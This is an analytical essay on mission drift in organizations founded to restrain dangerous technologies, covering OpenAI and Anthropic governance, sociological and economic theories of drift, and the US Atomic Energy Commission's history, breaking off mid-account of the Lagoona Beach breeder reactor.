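# Mission drift in organizations founded to restrain a dangerous technology

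## What counts as mission drift, and how it can be recognized

Some organizations that governments, scientists and entrepreneurs founded to keep dangerous technologies under control later promoted those technologies or profited from them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a much-debated case. Its founders incorporated it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would fund AI research and development, with results that would "benefit the public", according to the founding certificate quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, in The Flaw, recounts how some former employees objected in court and raised the question of mission drift.

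Mission drift is a lasting gap between the purpose an organization's founders gave it and what the organization does. A single bad decision is therefore not drift, and rewriting the mission statement does not end it. Under this definition, the two OpenAI documents do not by themselves show whether OpenAI has drifted, because a company can issue stock and still serve the public, and the 2015 certificate already referred to developing and distributing AI.

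Most research on mission drift concerns social enterprises, which pursue a social aim by commercial means. The best-known example is microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. In 2011, Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, accused several microfinance lenders of drifting toward profit. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) extended the idea to organizations of every kind. It defines mission drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, meaning whatever those outsiders take to be central and distinctive about the organization.

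On this account, outsiders judge whether an organization is true to itself (authenticity) and whether it is keeping up with the world around it (responsiveness). An organization can do well on one and badly on the other, so some kinds of drift are better than others. Authenticity depends partly on whether the change looks planned. Google's moves into robotics and biotechnology looked planned, and observers saw them as extensions of a search company. General Motors let its brands drift into one another's price ranges, and the cars no longer seemed true to their brands. Responsiveness depends on whether the change reaches the core of the business. Netflix seemed responsive when it began making its own programs, whereas the clothing firm Liz Claiborne met the decline of formal office wear with piecemeal adjustments and fell behind.

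Grimes and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their theory but do not test it. They also leave open whether drift that helps an organization survive benefits society, which is the question that matters most for a body that guards against a hazard. Under their definition, an inspectorate that quietly stops inspecting has not drifted if nobody outside notices. A definition based on the gap itself would count this as drift and treat outsiders' perceptions as evidence of it, though sometimes poor evidence.

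*Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020) responds that the theory assumes a single mission that everyone who matters understands and accepts, which few organizations have. The paper sorts missions into singular, segregated and integrated. Outsiders can tell fairly easily when an organization with a singular mission has strayed. When missions are segregated, different units pursue different purposes, so one group may see a decision as loyal while another sees it as a betrayal. An organization with an integrated mission tries to combine several purposes into one whole, and the paper finds no clear reference point for judging whether it has drifted. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into scientific research may be moving away from products or investing in better ones.

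They also object that Grimes and colleagues blur drift into strategic change. Earlier writers had used "drift" to mean something slow and unintended, which people often recognize only in retrospect. In a rejoinder, *Beyond hybridity*, Grimes and colleagues answered that their article had already dealt with the main criticism, and that all organizations, not just a special hybrid class, have to manage many values. The critics have the stronger argument on measurement, because nobody can say how far an organization has moved without first specifying where it started. Whether the change was intended matters less, since deliberate and unnoticed changes can take an organization equally far from its starting point.

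### Three starting points

For organizations that deal with dangerous technologies, "from where" has three common answers, which match the three kinds of mission only roughly.

Some organizations exist only to restrain a technology. Congress created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 to license and inspect nuclear plants, and gave it no duty to get more of them built. If such an organization starts promoting the industry, it has clearly drifted from its mission.

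Other organizations are founded with a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote a technology and to control its dangers. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency directs it to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that its help does not serve military ends. Promoting the technology is part of such an organization's mission, not a sign of drift. The organization would be drifting if it neglected one duty for the sake of the other over a long period, and judging that requires some idea of the balance its founders intended.

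The leading AI companies that talked about safety from the start set out to build the technology more safely than others would. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems" in pursuit of that mission. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by a team from OpenAI, states its public purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

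Drift is hardest to judge in these safer builders, because they pursue their protective goal by doing the dangerous activity. Raising billions of dollars or releasing a stronger model is what their founders said they would do, whereas comparable steps by a nuclear inspectorate would be strong evidence of drift. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how the capital that paid for Anthropic's computing power at the frontier also brought investors whose expectations of a return will increasingly compete with the mission. That investment can be read as either drift or part of the founders' plan.

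"More safely than others would" is also a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which the company never existed and its competitors built whatever they would have built. The company also largely judges its own safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI developers define what safety means, assess whether they have met their own standards and choose what to disclose. Outsiders can hold a company to a commitment if it is specific enough that they could tell when it was broken, and preferably if the company made it before knowing what it would have to give up to keep it. A company could promise, for example, to withhold a certain kind of model until it has passed certain tests, rather than promise only to be "responsible," which is too vague to check.

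### Changes that resemble drift

An old purpose and present conduct can part company for reasons that call for a different description.

An organization may depart from its original mission because lawmakers changed its mandate. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and charged the US Atomic Energy Commission with encouraging the new industry as well as regulating it. Officials who then encouraged the industry were obeying the law, so critics' objection is to Congress's decision, unless the agency lobbied for the new wording. It helps to check whether conduct changed before or after the law did. An organization that rewrites its own mission statement cannot defend itself this way, because the people whose conduct is in question wrote the new standard.

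An organization may also change course because the facts have changed. Grimes and colleagues give the example of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which recommitted itself to its existing business while its customers' habits changed. Consistency is not a virtue in such cases. An AI developer that once promised to publish its research might stop because it came to believe that publication helps criminals. Stopping would serve the founding purpose by other means, but the secrecy would also protect the developer's revenue. One fair test is whether new facts ever lead the organization to choose a course that earns it less money. If they always favor the more profitable course, adaptation is a poor explanation for the changes.

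A mission can drift only if someone sincerely held it. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's egalitarian mission and nonprofit status helped it recruit top researchers early on. That is weak evidence for or against sincerity, because sincere and insincere missions can both attract people. Private letters and minutes from the founding period are better evidence, but they often become public only through a lawsuit. If the founders never meant what they said, a safeguard that keeps the organization on its original course will not hold it to its stated mission.

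An organization can grow without abandoning its purpose. Yunus complained because many microfinance lenders had become for-profit companies. Their defenders replied that only public capital could expand lending enough to reach everyone who needed it, and the criticism then receded, according to Varendh-Mansson and colleagues. Loan figures can help distinguish growth from drift. A lender that makes more loans of the same size to the same sort of borrower has simply grown. If its average loan size rises, it may be moving toward richer customers, which is how researchers cited by Grimes and colleagues describe drift in microfinance.

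### Four observable signs

Motives are hard to see, so a finding of drift has to rest on things that leave records, such as the wording of the mandate, the division of money and staff, decisions made when the aims conflict, and who can overrule whom. Records of these four are available, at least in part, for nuclear agencies, biosafety bodies and AI companies.

An organization's published wording is the easiest evidence of drift to obtain, and also the easiest for the organization to change. Grimes and colleagues suggest that researchers compare an organization's actions with its published mission statement and track changes to the statement itself. In a practice they call abstracting, an organization broadens its description of itself until it covers both old and new activities, as Tesla did when it dropped "Motors" from its name. Drift therefore has to be measured against the founding text,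 because the revised description matches the organization's conduct again.

Budgets and headcounts are harder to misrepresent, provided they are measured as shares of the total. If a company's safety staff grows from 20 to 40 while its workforce grows from 100 to 800, the safety share falls from a fifth to a twentieth. The main weakness of this measure is that the organization decides which jobs count as safety.

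An organization shows whether it puts its mission or profit first only when the two conflict. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes such a conflict at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer-goods company Unilever bought in 2000 on terms that let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors put the mission, as they understood it, ahead of profit by announcing, over Unilever's objections, that the license of Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee would not continue. The next year Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee everything it needed to sell there in perpetuity, so a decision that was faithful to the directors' purpose ended up defeating it.

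OpenAI's nonprofit directors had a similar experience in November 2023. They used their legal power to dismiss Altman, then reversed course after 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Formal authority is therefore only a rough guide to who can overrule whom, but anyone assessing drift still needs to know who holds it, which varies with the organization's legal form.

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can sue them for breach of duty. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them. Donors cannot sue them in Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

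A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company to report on that benefit to shareholders at least every two years, but not to the public unless the company's own rules require it. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue over how the directors balance these interests, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, the directors' decision stands if they were informed and disinterested and some sensible person could have approved it.

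In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the directors of MPower Financing, a student lender, who had approved a deal that gave two creditors nearly 85% of the company. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximize stockholder value even in a change of control, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) reports. The public benefit corporation form therefore allows directors to put the mission first but does little to make them do so. Leaving the form has also been easier since 2020, when Delaware dropped the supermajority vote it had required for converting into or out of it, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains.

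In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a declared purpose instead of beneficiaries, so its founder or a court must appoint somebody to enforce it. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, uses a purpose trust to choose directors. Its legal advisers have written that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders may enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious because investors might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who allow a profitable risk. Fried and Reiter add that, under the structure in place in May 2026, a supermajority of stockholders could also abolish the trust.

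### The selection problem

Fried and Reiter identify only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians of a mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their judgment, the guardians at two of the three harmed or endangered investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. That is a high failure rate, but the sample is tiny. Failures are also easier to observe than successes. Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their conflicts privately for about two decades, so outsiders can study the dispute that became public but know almost nothing about the ones that were settled. Similarly, an agency that does its job for forty years is easy to overlook because it leaves mostly annual reports, rather than the lawsuits, hearings and leaked letters that follow a scandal.

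This skews explanations as well as rates. Suppose 80 of 100 organizations take money from the industry they watch, and 20 of the 100 drift, including 16 that took the money. A historian who studies only the 20 failures will find industry money in 80% of them and may well blame it. But 64 of the 80 organizations that didn't drift took it too, which is also 80%, so the money made no difference in this example.

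If drift is slow and people often see it only in retrospect, some organizations with uneventful records have already drifted and nobody has looked. Others kept their purpose but ran out of money and closed, and few people write their histories. Notorious cases can show in detail how a mechanism of drift worked in a particular organization. To learn how common drift is, or whether a safeguard prevents it, researchers also need to study organizations with the same kind of funding, law or structure, whether or not anything went wrong.

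## Theories of why organizations leave their founding purpose

Most theories of mission drift come from studies of political parties, charities, government agencies and listed companies. They disagree about who causes the drift: the organization's leaders, its staff, the outsiders it depends on, its owners or its rivals. Each explanation predicts different evidence, and a remedy for one kind of drift can make another kind worse.

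### Leaders, rules and survival

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels, who had been active in Germany's Social Democratic party, published *Political Parties*, a study of how officials came to dominate socialist parties and trade unions. He concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." *Oligarchy*, an extract from the book, argues that ten thousand members cannot meet, debate and decide, so they send delegates. At first they keep those delegates under tight control. Italian farm workers' leagues required a four-fifths vote to elect a chief, who then needed every member's signature before negotiating over wages. Many early English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. As the work grows more complicated, the organization needs people who understand law, administration and public speaking, and it starts to pay them. Members now see only summary reports and can hardly judge whether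 an official has decided well. Officials stay for years and support one another against challengers. In some German towns they took turns nominating one another for party congresses.

Oligarchy leads to drift because pursuing the founding purpose can threaten officials' interests. A revolutionary party that attempts a revolution risks its treasury, its newspapers and its officials' livelihoods, so its leaders keep postponing the revolution to protect the party. In his encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert*, Juan Linz lists this as only one of ten tendencies that Michels lumped together as "oligarchy", and warns that they need not occur together. Linz also describes the best-known counterexample, an American printers' union called the International Typographical Union, where two parties competed at the national level for more than fifty years. The union shows that oligarchy is not an iron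 law, but it can still be a tendency, and Linz cites studies that found similar processes elsewhere, even in the American Baptist Convention, which is committed to the independence of its local churches.

Michels expected leaders' power to grow in proportion to the organization's size. Large organizations whose members regularly replace their leaders would count against that. The theory would also be weaker as an explanation of drift if entrenched leaders often stayed closer to the founding purpose than their members did. Michels himself recorded an argument of this kind from Germany's revolutionary socialists, who wanted a strong central executive because they distrusted the party's newer recruits. A nuclear agency or an AI company has no mass membership to lose control of it, so only a narrower claim from the theory applies, which is that leaders are free to reinterpret the purpose when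 nobody can remove them and outsiders cannot judge their work.

The American sociologist Robert Merton traced the problem to officials lower in the hierarchy. His 1940 essay, reprinted in *Sociological Theory*, began with Max Weber's description of bureaucracy, in which trained, salaried experts apply general rules without waiting for instructions on each case. To make officials reliable, a bureaucracy drills them in its rules and rewards obedience with seniority and a pension. Merton argued that over the years, officials come to value the rules for their own sake and stop asking what purpose they serve. In his example, US officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole, because Byrd's Antarctic expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that Balchen needed.

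Goal displacement is the replacement of an organization's purpose by its means, such as its procedures, growth or survival. It can happen without greed or outside pressure, and it should do most damage when circumstances change in ways the rule-makers did not foresee. The theory would fit an inspectorate that kept completing its old checklist, instead of promptly rewriting it, while a new kind of fault spread. Rigidity also offers some protection, because companies find it hard to talk a rule-bound inspector into making exceptions.

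In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills examined what happens when an organization succeeds. He studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio and that ran the March of Dimes in the United States. By 1955 Jonas Salk's vaccine had put that goal within reach. The foundation had a national network of volunteers and a proven way of raising money, and Sills expected it to look for new work instead of closing. In 1958 it took up birth defects. Sociologists call this goal succession. It differs from goal displacement because the organization openly adopts a new purpose after largely achieving the old one. Few people would object to this case, but the same attachment to survival could be more troublesome in an organization that guards against a hazard, because its staff would have a reason to exaggerate the remaining danger.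 Organizations that closed once their work was done would be evidence against the theory.

### Allies, suppliers and regulated industries

Other theories put the cause outside the organization. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, control floods and develop a poor region. The authority needed local support, so it handed much of its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisory services. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decision-making to head off threats to its existence. The colleges brought in allies such as the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. The authority gained defenders, but in return its agricultural staff worked against other federal agencies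 that served poorer farmers, and it gave up a policy of keeping wide belts of public land around its reservoirs.

If co-optation causes drift, policy should shift after the newcomers arrive, in the direction they favor, and mostly in the areas they run. The Tennessee case only partly fits this pattern, because Harcourt Morgan, who led the farm program, sat on the authority's board from the beginning. He was a former president of the University of Tennessee, home to one of those colleges. Part of the influence Selznick traced was therefore present at the founding, and to that extent the authority had a divided mission from the start.

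*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, generalized the idea to anyone who supplies what an organization cannot do without. What they called resource dependence increases with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the difficulty of finding another supplier. An agency that collects a fee fixed by law from fifty companies depends on none of them. If it had to renegotiate its budget every year with one large company, it would soon learn to anticipate what that company disliked, even if no one made a threat. Computing power can create this dependence too. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

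The theory predicts that an organization will do what its supplier wants, and that its conduct will change when the supplier changes. It is easy to apply too broadly, because almost any decision pleases some supplier. A fair test requires naming the supplier and the demand beforehand, then checking whether organizations with other sources of supply resist the demand more often.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator toward the industry's own interests. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) attributed it to aging. Public anger, sometimes after decades of campaigning, pushes legislators to create a commission. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces companies with better lawyers. Then the public and legislators lose interest, and only the industry still pays close attention. The commission settles into its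 precedents, starts to worry about the industry's health, and in old age mostly protects it. On this view, old regulators should be more lenient than young ones, and an accident that revives public interest should make them stricter again, at least for a while.

The economist George Stigler thought a regulator could serve its industry without first going through a decline. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) he argued that industries usually seek regulation, because the state can keep competitors away and hold prices up. If a rule moves $100 million from 50 million households to ten companies, each company gains $10 million and will pay lobbyists to get the rule, while each household loses $2 and has little reason to find out about it. A regulator that serves its industry from the outset has not drifted, whatever purpose its founding law states. Stigler's theory differs most clearly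 from Bernstein's over a regulator's early years, when only Bernstein expects it to be strict. Stigler's theory is hard to reconcile with the existence of regulators that industries fought to prevent, and with Congress's decisions to deregulate American airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 over the objections of many established carriers.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that scholars diagnose capture too readily, often because a decision happened to please an industry. They wanted anyone alleging capture to state what the public interest required, in terms others can dispute, and to show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They also wanted evidence that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. A regulator's hiring from the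 industry is not enough evidence by itself. Carpenter had earlier shown, with a model of drug approval, that an honest regulator can favor large, established companies simply because it knows them better.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Their standard for proving capture is good, but when internal letters and minutes remain secret, a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

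### Paying for output when nobody can measure safety

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a mechanism that works even if everyone involved is honest. An employer gives a worker two duties but can measure only one of them. The paper's example is teaching, where test scores capture basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking. Safety is similarly harder to measure than output. In most years, neither a well-run plant nor a neglected one will report a serious accident, so a year's accident record is weak evidence of how much care the staff took.

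Suppose the worker puts effort t₁ into output and t₂ into safety. The employer sees only a noisy measure of output, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, and pays a fixed wage plus a reward α for each unit of x. As long as the worker does some of both tasks, the best reward is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on output and on safety. C is the burden of effort on the worker, and C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ describe how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. C₁₂ is positive if working harder on output makes safety work more burdensome, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is then the amount of safety effort the worker drops for each extra unit of output effort. The denominator lowers the reward when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

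In an example with no noise, the denominator equals 1, and an extra unit of effort is worth $10 on output or $8 on safety. If the two tasks do not compete, the employer should pay the full $10 for output. If each unit of effort on output displaces half a unit of safety effort, the best reward is 10 − 8 × ½, or $6. An employer who still pays $10 gets too much output and too little safety. If the displacement is one for one and safety effort is worth $12, the best reward is 10 − 12, or −$2, so the employer should not reward output at all, even if it can be measured perfectly.

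Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they like it. In one case, they prove that a flat wage is best. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful the builder is, and without care the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to focus only on the deadline.

Organizations respond to rewards in much the same way. If a legislature praises an agency for the number of reactors it licenses, or a market pays a company for the products it sells, the organization shifts its attention toward licenses or products without anybody deciding to neglect safety. The effect on safety depends on the sign of C₁₂, which shows whether the two tasks compete for effort or help each other. Good maintenance, for example, can both prevent accidents and reduce the time a plant stands idle, and in such cases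 rewarding output improves safety. The theory would be wrong if poorly measured safety work did not decline under strong rewards for output, even where the two competed for the same people and hours.

The paper's supporting evidence comes from ordinary business rather than from dangerous technologies. American electronics firms chose between employing their own salespeople and using independent agents, and the best predictor that they would employ their own was difficulty in measuring an individual's sales. Fast-food franchisees paid the chain royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns match the model's predictions.

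Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer dividing tasks between two workers should give the measurable tasks to one and the unmeasurable tasks to the other, and offer strong rewards only to the first. This is a theoretical argument for moving responsibility for safety out of an agency that promotes a technology. Separation does not address resource dependence or capture, because the new safety agency would still need a budget and deal with the industry every day.

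### Shareholders who would vote no but sell anyway

Investors can push a company to abandon its social commitments even if most of them would rather it kept them. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call this loss of commitments under market pressure amoral drift. In their example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. The clean choice gives up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of damage, so it is better for society by $10. A shareholder would vote for it if she gave a dollar of damage more than five-sixths the weight of a dollar of profit.

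Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and announces that shareholders who refuse will have to accept $110 later. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail should sell at $120 and buy back at $100. One who expects it to succeed should also sell, because $120 is more than $110. So everybody sells, and the bidder earns $30 by making the company dirty. Nobody has a financial reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because they would have to pay $150 for something worth $100 once it was clean.

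Shareholders who care about other people still sell to a harmful bidder, because they feel responsible only to the extent that their own choice affects the outcome. For example, a shareholder might gain $10 for certain by selling, while the takeover would do $30 million of net damage to other people. She gives their losses half the weight of her own, so causing the takeover would feel as bad to her as losing $15 million. But her shares have only a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter, so selling them feels as bad as losing $1.50. She sells because the $10 gain is larger.

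If the same takeover is put to a ballot, her vote matters only if it is decisive. Her vote therefore secures her the $10 only in the rare case where it also causes the damage. The odds of one in ten million apply to both the gain and the damage, so they cancel out. She compares $10 with $15 million and votes against the takeover.

Dispersed ownership makes a company easy to buy and corrupt, but Hart and Zingales (2022) argue in *The New Corporate Governance* that it also makes shareholders vote more generously, because each has less to lose. In their hypothetical example, the retailer Costco could stop giving antibiotics to chickens at a cost of 120, for a public benefit of 180. If three people owned Costco equally, each would vote to stop only if they gave other people's welfare at least 40% of the weight they gave their own. With a hundred equal owners, the necessary weight falls to about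 2%.

The argument depends on an unusual assumption about morality. Hart and Zingales concede that shareholders who followed Kant and acted only as they would want everyone to act would refuse such bids. Such takeovers are also much harder in the United States than they once were. Delaware's courts have made it hard to pay shareholders who hold out much less than those who sell, and a board can adopt a "poison pill", a defense that in effect forces a bidder to win a vote first.

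Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that the law requires them to maximize financial returns. For their 2022 paper, they checked the guidelines of the five largest mutual fund families and found that four promised to pursue economic value, while only Fidelity used broader language. They also cite research by Sophie Shive and a colleague, which found that privately held companies curb pollution more than listed ones. That finding fits the theory, though private and listed companies differ in other ways. A stronger test would compare listed companies whose shareholders vote on social questions with similar ones whose shareholders do not.

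### Founder control

A founder who foresees all this can try to keep control. Hart and Zingales consider several ways to do so: shares with extra votes, a board that outsiders can replace only a few members at a time, a purpose written into the charter, or a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. A founder can also leave a large block of shares to a charitable foundation. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts would strictly enforce a written purpose, and they note that a board nobody can remove will also protect incompetent managers. Founders' wishes do not always outlive them, and Hart and Zingales give the Ford Foundation as an example.

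A founder who controls a company can stop others from changing its purpose, but she can still change it herself. In the same model, she keeps the company clean only if the weight she puts on damage is greater than the profit she gives up divided by the damage she prevents. If her weight is 0.9 and she would prevent $60 of damage, she will give up $50 of profit (50/60 is about 0.83) but not $55 (55/60 is about 0.92). If a more lucrative technology raises the profit she gives up from $50 to $55, she switches, even though her values haven't changed.

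Drift under a controlling founder should therefore come when the money at stake grows, without a change of leader. If a founder kept turning down ever larger sums, that would be evidence that they valued the mission very highly. Outsiders can rarely know at the start how much a founder values it. This is especially hard with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had a mixture of social and commercial aims, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Michels would add that colleagues and followers come to see a long-serving leader as indispensable, which makes them less likely to object when the leader puts money ahead of the mission.

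### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders, of whom a private start-up has few, but gave large stakes in future profits to engineers and computing suppliers. They had little choice, because skilled engineers and computing power are scarce and expensive, start-ups are short of cash, and banks are generally unwilling to lend to them. The chapter calls these engineers and suppliers superstakeholders. If they are unhappy, they can take away the company's staff or servers, whereas unhappy shareholders can sell their shares.

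Shares also change what employees want. A plan might have an even chance of bankrupting the company or making it ten times as valuable. An engineer who receives only a salary may lose her job and has little to gain. If she also holds $1 million in shares, she has an even chance of seeing them rise to $10 million, so the plan looks attractive. Many employees normally restrain reckless owners, but they stop doing so when they stand to gain this much from the risk. They also have less to fear from failure than most workers, because other AI companies are eager to hire them.

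The chapter's main example is the staff revolt that reversed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023, though it describes its reading of people's motives as speculative. Employees might have acted out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. Comparing how often employees with large and small shareholdings threatened to leave would help test whether their shares were the reason. If the rates were the same, they probably were not.

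The remedies the chapter considers have known problems. A company could grant more shares when it meets safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, which is the difficulty Holmstrom and Milgrom started from. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. A company could instead raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. It could then pay staff and suppliers in cash, and its owners would lose money by dropping the mission. But few investors want to lend on such terms. Going public would widen the pool of investors, but it would also add the dispersed shareholders of the original theory to the superstakeholders the company already has.

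### The argument for staying at the frontier

Competition can also push an organization away from its purpose. Hart and Zingales qualify the common belief that competition drives out good behavior. If prices fall so low that a company could make only a small profit by dirty means and none by clean ones, its shareholders give up less by closing it than they would have given up by running it cleanly in better times. But with only two competitors, a clean company may lose the whole market to a cheaper, dirtier rival that does more damage than the company would have done itself. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

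People who found AI companies in the name of safety often argue that someone will build very powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part. In their view, whoever leads will set the industry's habits, study the most advanced systems first and influence governments. A careful company that falls behind loses these advantages and does not stop development, since engineers and investors who care less about the risks can go elsewhere. They conclude that a careful company must stay at the frontier, which means raising enormous sums, buying computing power and selling products.

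Whether a careful company reduces the danger by joining the race depends largely on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10% if a careless company leads and 4% if a careful one does. If the careful company enters with an even chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 10% to 7%. But if its entry makes both companies hurry, and the two risks rise to 14% and 8%, the overall risk becomes 11%, and it should have stayed out. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race mathematically and finds that the danger can increase when there are more competitors or when competitors know more about one another's progress.

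Critics object that the argument can justify any step, including any release, investor or military customer, as long as the company remains a little more careful than someone else, because a worse rival is nearly always conceivable. Two companies can use it against each other at the same time, each convinced that it is the careful one. And because a purely commercial company would expand anyway, nobody can tell from a company's expansion whether its founders believe the argument.

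The argument that a company can reduce the danger by leading is easy to abuse, but it may still be true. If a company's leaders race only because others would race without them, they should welcome binding rules that slow every company equally. Leaders who cite the race while lobbying against such rules need another justification for opposing them, such as a belief that the rules would not bind foreign rivals.

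## The US Atomic Energy Commission: evidence from the archives

The US Atomic Energy Commission ran America's military and civilian nuclear programs from 1947 until Congress broke it up in 1974. Critics often cite it as proof that a dual mandate fails. Historians know its private deliberations unusually well because its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, hired historians and opened the files to them, including minutes of closed meetings, staff papers and officials' memos. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) reports that he had complete access to the relevant documents and that the agency did not interfere with his conclusions. Historians employed by a regulator may still be kind to earlier regulators, but their books contain a good deal that the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep quiet.

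Historians can learn from such records who knew about a danger, what reasons officials gave one another and which reports they held back. But officials knew that someone was taking minutes. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman from 1953 to 1958, once read a prepared statement into the minutes to make a colleague appear to be at fault.

### Bombs first, then power stations

Congress created the commission in 1946 to keep atomic energy under government control, mostly by civilians rather than the army. Its five commissioners had to produce nuclear explosives and weapons. The law also encouraged peaceful uses, but the commissioners postponed major work on these until the weapons program was well established. Private companies could not own reactors. Control of atomic energy in 1946 therefore meant secrecy and state ownership, and had little to do with protecting people who lived near a power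 station.

In 1954 Congress reversed its policy, mainly because it feared losing prestige if other countries, especially the Soviet Union, developed civilian nuclear power first. The new Atomic Energy Act let companies own reactors. Besides its weapons work, the commission now had to both promote the nuclear power industry and regulate its safety.

The commission's promotional work came from a change in the law, so it was not drift. The commission launched its main program for attracting private companies in January 1955, after the law had changed. Some commissioners had wanted the change, including Thomas Murray, who warned in a 1953 speech of a "nuclear power race". But *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes a broad political consensus for it. A charge of drift has to rest on how the commission treated its safety duty after 1954, and Congress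 had left it wide discretion over how to balance safety and promotion.

Congress also kept pressing for speed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of eighteen senators and representatives, handled all atomic legislation and had a legal right to know what the commission was doing. In 1956 its Democratic members thought private industry was too slow and backed a bill that would have made the commission build six reactors itself. The House defeated the bill in July, 203 to 191. Strauss had insisted that companies would do the job better, and he now needed reactors to support that claim.

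### The Lagoona Beach permit

One of the projects he pointed to was a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder there. This type of reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would carry away the heat.

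Engineers had little experience with breeders, and some of it was bad. In a safe design, the chain reaction slows down as the reactor gets hotter. In the government's small experimental breeder in Idaho, it sped up under some conditions, and in November 1955 part of the core melted during a test, in an accident that lasted about two seconds.

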